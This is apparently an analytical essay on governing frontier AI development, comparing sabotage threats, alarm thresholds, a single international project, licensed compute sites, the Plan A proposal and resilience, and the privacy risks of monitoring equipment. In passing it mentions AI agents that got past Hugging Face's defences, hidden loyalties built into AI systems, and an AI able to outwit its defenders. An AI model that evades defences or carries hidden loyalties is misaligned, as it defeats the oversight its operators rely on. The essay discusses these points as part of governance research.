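The evidence from nuclear programmes is less reassuring. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009, but Iran soon replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues from Iraqi sources that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret weapons programme. Sabotaged AI developers would have the same reason to hide, and they could recover faster because they can keep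 copies of their weights and code elsewhere.

A threat also has to be clear to deter anyone, and no government has said how much AI progress would provoke an attack. With nuclear weapons, each side at least knew what counted as a launch. An AI project can advance in small steps, so it isn't obvious when a rival must act, and a rival that waits for certainty may act too late. It could also attack the wrong site. If two of 52 flagged sites are covert, an attack on one chosen at random would hit an innocent site 96% of the time, and the country attacked might have nuclear weapons.

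These problems get worse as the number of developers grows. A government might be able to watch three rival projects closely enough to know when to act, but it could not do so for thirty. If training is spread over many small sites, there is also no single site whose loss would stop it. The threat of sabotage may make two governments somewhat more cautious if each has only a few large projects. But it is a poor substitute for inspections, because an attacker needs better information than an inspector does and has to be right the first time.

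### Acting on an ambiguous alarm

An overseer needs a rule for acting before it knows whether an alarm is real. Let C be the cost of a response if the developer turns out to be innocent, and H the harm the response prevents if the developer is guilty. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of guilt is at least

C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose that a violation would do $10 billion of harm and that renting an H100 costs $2.50 an hour. Stopping a cluster of 16,000 chips for three days costs about $2.9 million, so the overseer should do it if the chance of guilt is above 0.03%. A flagged site with a 3.5% chance of being covert is well above that threshold. Closing the developer permanently might cost $100 billion, so the overseer should be at least 91% sure of guilt before doing so.

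It makes sense, then, to start with steps that take little effort and are easy to reverse. The overseer could first order the developer to preserve its logs and saved models so that evidence doesn't disappear. It could then ask for an explanation within a day, and rerun a sample of the suspicious work while it waits. If the explanation doesn't fit the records, it could pause that job and send inspectors. Fines, prosecutions and the loss of a licence should wait for a finding by people who did not raise the alarm.

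The calculation has a limit, because the cost of pausing innocent developers adds up. Fifty wrongful three-day pauses would cost about $144 million, and a developer that learned how to set off the alarms could get its competitors paused. The overseer would probably have to compensate developers it had wrongly stopped. It could not order a pause over one alarm from one chip, since 100,000 chips might produce thousands of such alarms an hour.

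Punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence, because a developer gains less from honesty if it may pay the penalty anyway. If honest developers face a chance f of a wrongful penalty, the condition for deterrence becomes

q ≥ (G + f × P) ÷ (G + P)

If a developer would gain $10 billion by breaking the rule and faces a $10 billion penalty if caught, a 10% chance of being wrongly penalized when it complies raises the chance of detection needed to deter it from 50% to 55%.

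The overseer could remove much of the ambiguity about suspected breaches by treating a refusal to hand over records or admit inspectors as a violation in itself, with the same penalty as the suspected breach. Guilty developers would then gain nothing by stalling until a training run is over, and innocent ones could clear themselves by cooperating. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission fine a company that withholds information or access to a model.

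## Fewer developers or more oversight: the trade-offs

Almost every method of overseeing AI developers costs more or detects less as the number of developers grows. Governments could therefore try to reduce that number. They could also keep the same number of companies but gather their chips at a few sites, or make AI research public so that outsiders can help check it. Or they could accept that they can't control development and focus on protecting people from the results.

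### One project in place of many

In March 1946, advisers to the US State Department considered how to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Their Acheson–Lilienthal Report concluded that inspecting rival national programmes offered "no prospect of security". Peaceful and military nuclear work looked so similar that inspectors would have had to judge the purpose of each activity, and governments would have disputed every judgement. The advisers proposed that an international body control all uranium and thorium, starting at the mines, so that any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

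Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that governments should consider the same idea for AI. One body would control enough of the advanced chip supply that nobody could build the most powerful AI without it. Outside that body, inspectors would only have to check that nobody had assembled a large cluster. They wouldn't need to rerun training, read a company's plans or decide whether a job was safety research.

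The weakest-link formula also supports having a single project. If thirty developers each have a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is about 45%, so a single project would need a 45% annual chance of its own to be as risky. It would also have no competitors, so its managers could delay a model without losing customers.

Proposals for a joint project differ on who would run it. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, in which many countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian project. He isn't sure it is the right plan. Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a European version with one centre for staff and up to five for computing. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*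 (2025) proposes that "bridge powers", countries outside the American and Chinese blocs, build frontier AI together. The last two projects would each add a developer and remove none, unless the United States and China closed or restrained their own developers.

A purely American project is easier to imagine, because one government could create it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains that the president might use the Defense Production Act to claim most of the country's AI compute, which would stop private frontier training without nationalising any company. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this. China would still have its own developers, so the race between countries would continue. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, two teams are much safer than thirty, but that helps only if each country has just one team.

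The 1946 plan failed. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June, with a rule that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union refused to accept it and wanted the United States to give up its bombs first. President Truman thought he could wait because he believed the Soviets would never build a bomb of their own, but they tested one in August 1949.

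In one way, an AI monopoly would be harder to create now than a nuclear monopoly would have been in 1946. Only one country had the bomb then, whereas two countries now have leading AI companies, with shareholders and customers who would resist. But Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that AI might move towards a monopoly by itself if larger developers gain ever larger advantages. In that case, limits on development could backfire by slowing the leader and keeping many rivals close behind, all tempted to cheat. The evidence that AI is moving towards a monopoly is mixed. Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated, but the leading models are nearly tied and the best open-weight models are only months behind.

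The main objection to having one project is that it could concentrate power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that if a few people choose the goals of AI systems that run much of the economy, the government and the armed forces, they could end up making all the important decisions. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes for this reason that centralising is "probably net bad", though with great uncertainty. An international body would still carry this risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that one state, or a group of states, could capture it and shut out the rest, and that countries in the Global South would have particular reason to worry.

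Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest two ways to limit this danger. Training software could require a secret key from each major power, so that no large run could start unless all of them agreed. The body could also put its machines where any major power could easily attack them and stop the project by force. Both arrangements protect against misuse by giving several governments a veto, but a government could also use its veto to block useful work until it won a concession on something else.

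A single project would also concentrate the risks of theft and flawed training. A spy who stole its weights would have the most capable AI in the world, and a flaw in its training methods would affect every model it made. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) found that American AI infrastructure relies on Chinese manufacturers for important components, some of which China could tamper with. It concluded that the United States has to fix such weaknesses whether or not it starts a national project. A large project would make fixing them more urgent.

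With no competitors to expose its mistakes, the project would need critics inside it. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block new training runs. Staff could file a formal dissent through a representative who protects their identity, and the project would have to resolve the complaint, not just record it. For emergencies, she points to CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay in sending them from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

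Finally, a monopoly on frontier AI covers only the most advanced systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that if modest AI could help someone make a biological weapon, governments would need worldwide verification anyway. In that case, most of the savings on inspection would disappear.

### Many developers on a few monitored sites

The number of companies and the number of sites are separate choices. Brundage's single project could spread its machines over several places, and dozens of companies could train models at a handful of shared sites. I have found no full blueprint for such shared sites. The closest is Emery-Xu and colleagues' observation that much of the work on code and data could stay decentralised even if one body controlled the computing.

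Companies would keep their own staff, methods and customers, and would rent chips at licensed sites where inspectors had permanently installed their equipment.

Concentrating AI compute in fewer sites could greatly reduce the number of inspectors needed. All the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025 would fit into 11 sites the size of Colossus 2, which would need 220 inspectors at 20 per site. Putting 20 at each of the world's roughly 215 large AI data centres would take 4,300. Doubling the number of developers wouldn't change the number of site inspectors, because the taps and power sensors monitor chips regardless of who rents them. It would still double the number of evaluators inside companies, because site inspectors can see what ran but not why.

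An authority could send all new chips to licensed sites without moving existing ones. If the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, these sites would hold 84% of it after two years. Large cloud companies already operate in a similar way, renting computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic.

However, a landlord knows how many chips each tenant uses, when a big run starts and how long it lasts, even if it never sees the tenant's weights. Some landlords also compete with their tenants or own shares in them. European law separates the companies that run electricity grids from those that sell electricity for a similar reason, and an authority could require the same separation between AI sites and developers. Whoever controlled the sites could also cut off a company for political reasons, so tenants would need a quick way to appeal to a court.

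Countries without a site would depend on those that had one, and a power failure or an attack could stop a dozen companies at once. The arrangement also would not cover a developer that needs only a small cluster, which it can keep in its own building.

### Plan A: dozens of companies in the open

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, goes in the opposite direction from a monopoly. In the scenario, governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Meanwhile they let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Astral Codex Ten explains how the deal would work:

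1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and establish where the existing ones are.
2. Nearly all chips go to licensed data centres, which each country's auditors can inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.
3. Existing companies keep training and selling models there, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time.
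4. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the most gifted humans, and researchers use those models to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

The plan also requires "total research transparency". *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes this as letting everyone see roughly whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code, and run any experiment that a researcher can run. A government that dislikes what it sees can ask the other governments to ban it.

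The AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies mainly to avoid concentrated power. It fears that the winner of a secret race would control the world's only superintelligent AI for some months, a danger even if the AI were perfectly obedient. If many companies in many countries have similar models, no single group can have this control. Models from different companies can also monitor one another, and are less likely to all share the same hidden flaw.

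Public research would also make many developers easier to monitor, because rivals that can read one another's training code should notice many more breaches. Cotra adds that openness would make it harder for a company to build secret loyalties into systems that governments and armies rely on.

*Total research transparency would be nice* says that making AI research public would require governments to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and would require the United States to surrender much of its lead over China. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks a more limited system based on outside auditors is more likely. Such a system would bring back the shortage of qualified people that public research was supposed to relieve.

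Each country would also be able to destroy the other's AI compute. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In this version, unlike the original, governments would agree to be vulnerable and would know where the targets were. The 1972 treaty on missile defences is a partial precedent, because in it the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to hide their systems from each other's satellites.

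*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that this threat is much less stable than nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect missiles in flight, but governments would depend on experts to tell them that an AI project had become dangerous, and experts disagree. A country whose economy relied less on AI could also destroy everyone's chips to gain an advantage, for reasons unrelated to safety. The critique's main complaint is that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before a country carries out the threat. In the scenario, a practice is unacceptable if most nations think it unsafe, with each nation's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

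Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thinks transparency plus the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation, even if governments had to improvise a response to each dispute. That may be right once the deal exists, but it is less persuasive as a reason to sign, because a government would be accepting a definite danger to its economy in exchange for protection from an uncertain one.

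### What happens to Plan A if small clusters are enough

Plan A depends on dangerous AI needing many chips. If a small cluster were enough to train it, inspectors couldn't find every site that could do so, no government could threaten to destroy them all, and developers could learn how to build it from public research. Astral Codex Ten writes that deals without trust become impossible once university-scale hardware is enough.

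As a rough calculation, suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁷ FLOP when the deal begins. A cluster of 100 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of peak speed performs about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so algorithms would have to become about 1,600 times as efficient. At the recent rate of sixfold a year, this would take just over four years. For the deal to last the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, efficiency would have to grow less than twofold a year, even if chips didn't improve. The plan therefore has to restrict research into better algorithms as well as count chips.

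Leahy and Alfour's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* gives a real example of falling costs. Training GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, may have cost about $43,000 originally, and training an equivalent model now costs about $73. The cost fell by a factor of 2.5 per year over seven years, partly because hardware became cheaper. At that rate, the deal in the calculation above would last about eight years.

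Plan A's defenders can answer that a secret project would also advance slowly. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship held for a project with a two-hundredth of the world's research compute, it would be about 60 times slower and would need ten years to do what the open projects could do in two months at full speed. This extrapolates well beyond the tenfold cut that the estimate covers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden breakthroughs that work with very little compute have been rare.

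Even without a secret project, the plan could let a dangerous surplus of chips build up. The rules would keep these chips out of capabilities research, but if the deal collapsed, companies could quickly use them for it. Tom Davidson calls this surplus "dry tinder". The AI Futures Project's reply considers limiting the number of chips instead, which would also be easier to enforce. But the plan's promised benefits, such as new medicines and rapid growth, depend on having a great many chips.

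Governments might also decide not to leave such powerful technology in private hands. A reader commenting on the *AI 2040* launch post (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) objected that a government worried enough to make a deal with China would probably take over the companies too. Plan A's dozens of companies could then become two national projects.

Leahy and Alfour, of the campaign group ControlAI, would ban superintelligence everywhere, as MIRI's draft treaty would. They oppose an American ban on new data centres, because companies could build abroad or improve their algorithms instead. The international agreement they propose would take effect only once enough countries had joined, so no country would have to stop first. Any of the plans that need several governments could include the same condition.

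### Rules on use, and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put much less effort into controlling who develops AI. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to get better at withstanding misuse and accidents. They call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Koonin makes a similar recommendation because of his doubts about inspection, but Kapoor and colleagues also rely on an argument about speed.

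They accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to arrive more slowly because people and organisations take time to change. AI may discover a drug in days, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. They see this delay as a reason to improve the trials, for example through better computer simulation, rather than to relax. An earlier essay by two of them, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which also changed the world, rather than with a separate species.

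Resilience is especially useful when there are dozens of developers, because it doesn't require knowing who they are. If better defences halved each developer's yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%, the chance of at least one such incident among thirty developers would fall from 45% to 26%. Inspectors would have to halve the risk at all thirty to achieve the same result. Stronger software also protects against undeclared sites, foreign developers and models that anyone can download. For example, Hugging Face's defences caught OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did.

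Those defences didn't keep the agents out, though, and rules on use would not have covered a model that OpenAI had never released. Some attacks may have no good defence. No country can vaccinate its population against a new virus in a day, the way a hospital can install a software update. And resilience offers little protection against an AI that can outwit the defenders.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on how soon AI could automate its own development. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers produced by frontier AI agents, and they see a growing gap between AI performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Anthropic, however, estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. Both can be true, because an AI that can't yet write a good paper alone can still help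 a company greatly by doing well-defined research tasks. Results like these also go out of date within months.

A policy can combine the two approaches. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that governments decide in advance how much automation of AI research is too dangerous. If companies passed that point, governments would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Even Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. But governments would still need auditors, because they couldn't act on that threshold without measurements from inside the companies.

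### The four courses compared

The entries in this table are judgements, and they assume that each plan works roughly as its supporters intend.

| | One project or monopoly | Many developers, few sites | Plan A | Rules on use and resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusiveness | Low outside the project | High at the sites, moderate in companies | Very high | Low for developers |
| Weights and trade secrets | All in one place | Companies keep them, but in shared buildings | Research is public; weights stay under guard | Companies keep them |
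| Customers' privacy | Depends on one provider | Depends on what the taps record | Weak for most uses | Much as now |
| Cost | Closing or buying out companies | Building licensed sites | Licensed sites, plus lost trade secrets | Better defences throughout society |
| Speed of beneficial progress | Depends on one set of managers | Little changed | Slower at the frontier, fast elsewhere | Fastest, if no disaster occurs |
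| Concentration of power | Highest | Moderate, mostly with site owners | Low among companies, high among governments | Left to the market |
| Trust needed between states | A great deal, if international | Some | Little trust, but detailed agreement | Least |

Plan A's supporters expect the economy to keep growing quickly during a slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe it roughly doubling every year even under the plan. This forecast comes from the authors' own economic model, and no large economy has ever grown nearly that fast. If the forecast is too optimistic, the delay sacrifices less than it seems to, because there was less growth to delay, but governments and companies would also gain less in return for what they give up under the plan.

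The table also shows why a government's choice may depend on whether it is ahead. A leading country has more to lose from an agreement that enforces a tie, while one that is behind gains from it. Kokotajlo agrees that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal. If China expects to catch up anyway, as the LessWrong critique suggests it might, it has less reason to accept intrusive inspections.

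### Who gains from strict rules

Critics often say that large AI companies support regulation because it keeps out competitors. The fixed cost of oversight lends this claim some weight. Thirteen evaluators and auditors at $400,000 each would cost $5.2 million a year. At $31,000 per H100, that is about 0.01% of the cost of OpenAI's chips, but about 17% of the cost of a start-up's 1,000 H100s. A rule that required every developer to pay for the same inspection would therefore protect the largest developers. An authority can avoid much of this effect by exempting small developers from full audits and charging fees in proportion to compute.

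Some rules favour the leaders in less obvious ways. A cap set as a percentage of each company's compute preserves the existing order, because the company with the most chips is still allowed to do the most research. Requiring a licence before a large training run favours companies that already have one. An agreement that limited frontier AI to a few countries would divide the world into what Emery-Xu and colleagues call "haves" and "have-nots", as nuclear arms control did. They suggest guaranteeing the excluded countries access to AI's benefits.

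But strict rules don't always help incumbents. Plan A would give the leaders' methods to dozens of rivals, and it predicts that the leading AI companies would strongly oppose it. Companies that are behind also lobby for their own interests. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the French developer Mistral cited the need to catch up when it lobbied for looser European rules. A useful test of any rule is whether a new company with a good idea could still reach the frontier while obeying it.

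Regulators can also come to serve the companies they regulate. The AI Futures Project expects governments to face tens of trillions of dollars of economic pressure during an intelligence explosion, and lists the design of a regulator that resists capture as unfinished work. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but an authority that licensed only five developers would still depend on them for information, its staff's future jobs and much of its political support.

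### How monitoring tools could be abused

Equipment that detects forbidden training could also let a government read what people ask AI. As the LessWrong critique describes Plan A, optical taps would let government monitors read most traffic at AI data centres. Companies could promise immediate deletion of customers' data on only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. A weaker, probabilistic promise could cover another 100 million, and up to 100 billion would have no promise at all. If companies used all of these allowances, about 99.9% of the world's AI compute would carry no promise of deletion.

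The limits would matter less at first because the scenario has only about 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029. But the plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models, so people who wanted privacy could not run one on their own machines. The critique compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on a person's computer. That comparison is fair if people use AI for business plans, medical advice and election campaigns.

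Kokotajlo replied that surveillance could be even worse with a few secretive companies, and that Plan A would still work without the ban on open weights and with much more private use. Another commenter pointed out that the American government can already demand many stored conversations. But it usually has to ask a company for them and give a reason, and it can't obtain conversations the company never kept.

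Some verification requires less access. Under the recomputation design on MIRI's website, rerunning 3,000 replies at each of thirty developers would expose 90,000 replies, and only to computers in a sealed room. That is enough for an overseer that only wants to know whether chips are training a new model. It would need to read far more to also catch people misusing AI, so each additional purpose increases the risk to privacy.

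Governments have misused inspections before. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq never readmitted that inspection body, and did not admit its successor's inspectors until late 2002. An inspector with access to an AI company's training code could pass the code to a competitor in the inspector's home country, and a government able to switch off chips remotely could use that power to win a trade dispute.

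One LessWrong commenter objects more generally that every plan for controlling AI has a similar version in which the people running it also take power. Governments could sign Plan A and quietly drop its privacy rules, because the rest of the system would work just as well without them. Someone in the same discussion replies that power can be more or less concentrated, and that several governments watching one another are better than one dictator. That is true, but those governments would have little reason to protect one another's citizens.

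The best protection is equipment that can't reveal more than the rule requires, whoever controls it. Separate parties could hold the keys, independent engineers could inspect the design, and a court could rule on any request to read the content. But Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that publishing how a device works also helps people who want to tamper with it. Governments would need to settle these limits before installing the equipment, because an agency that can read the traffic is unlikely to give up that ability later.
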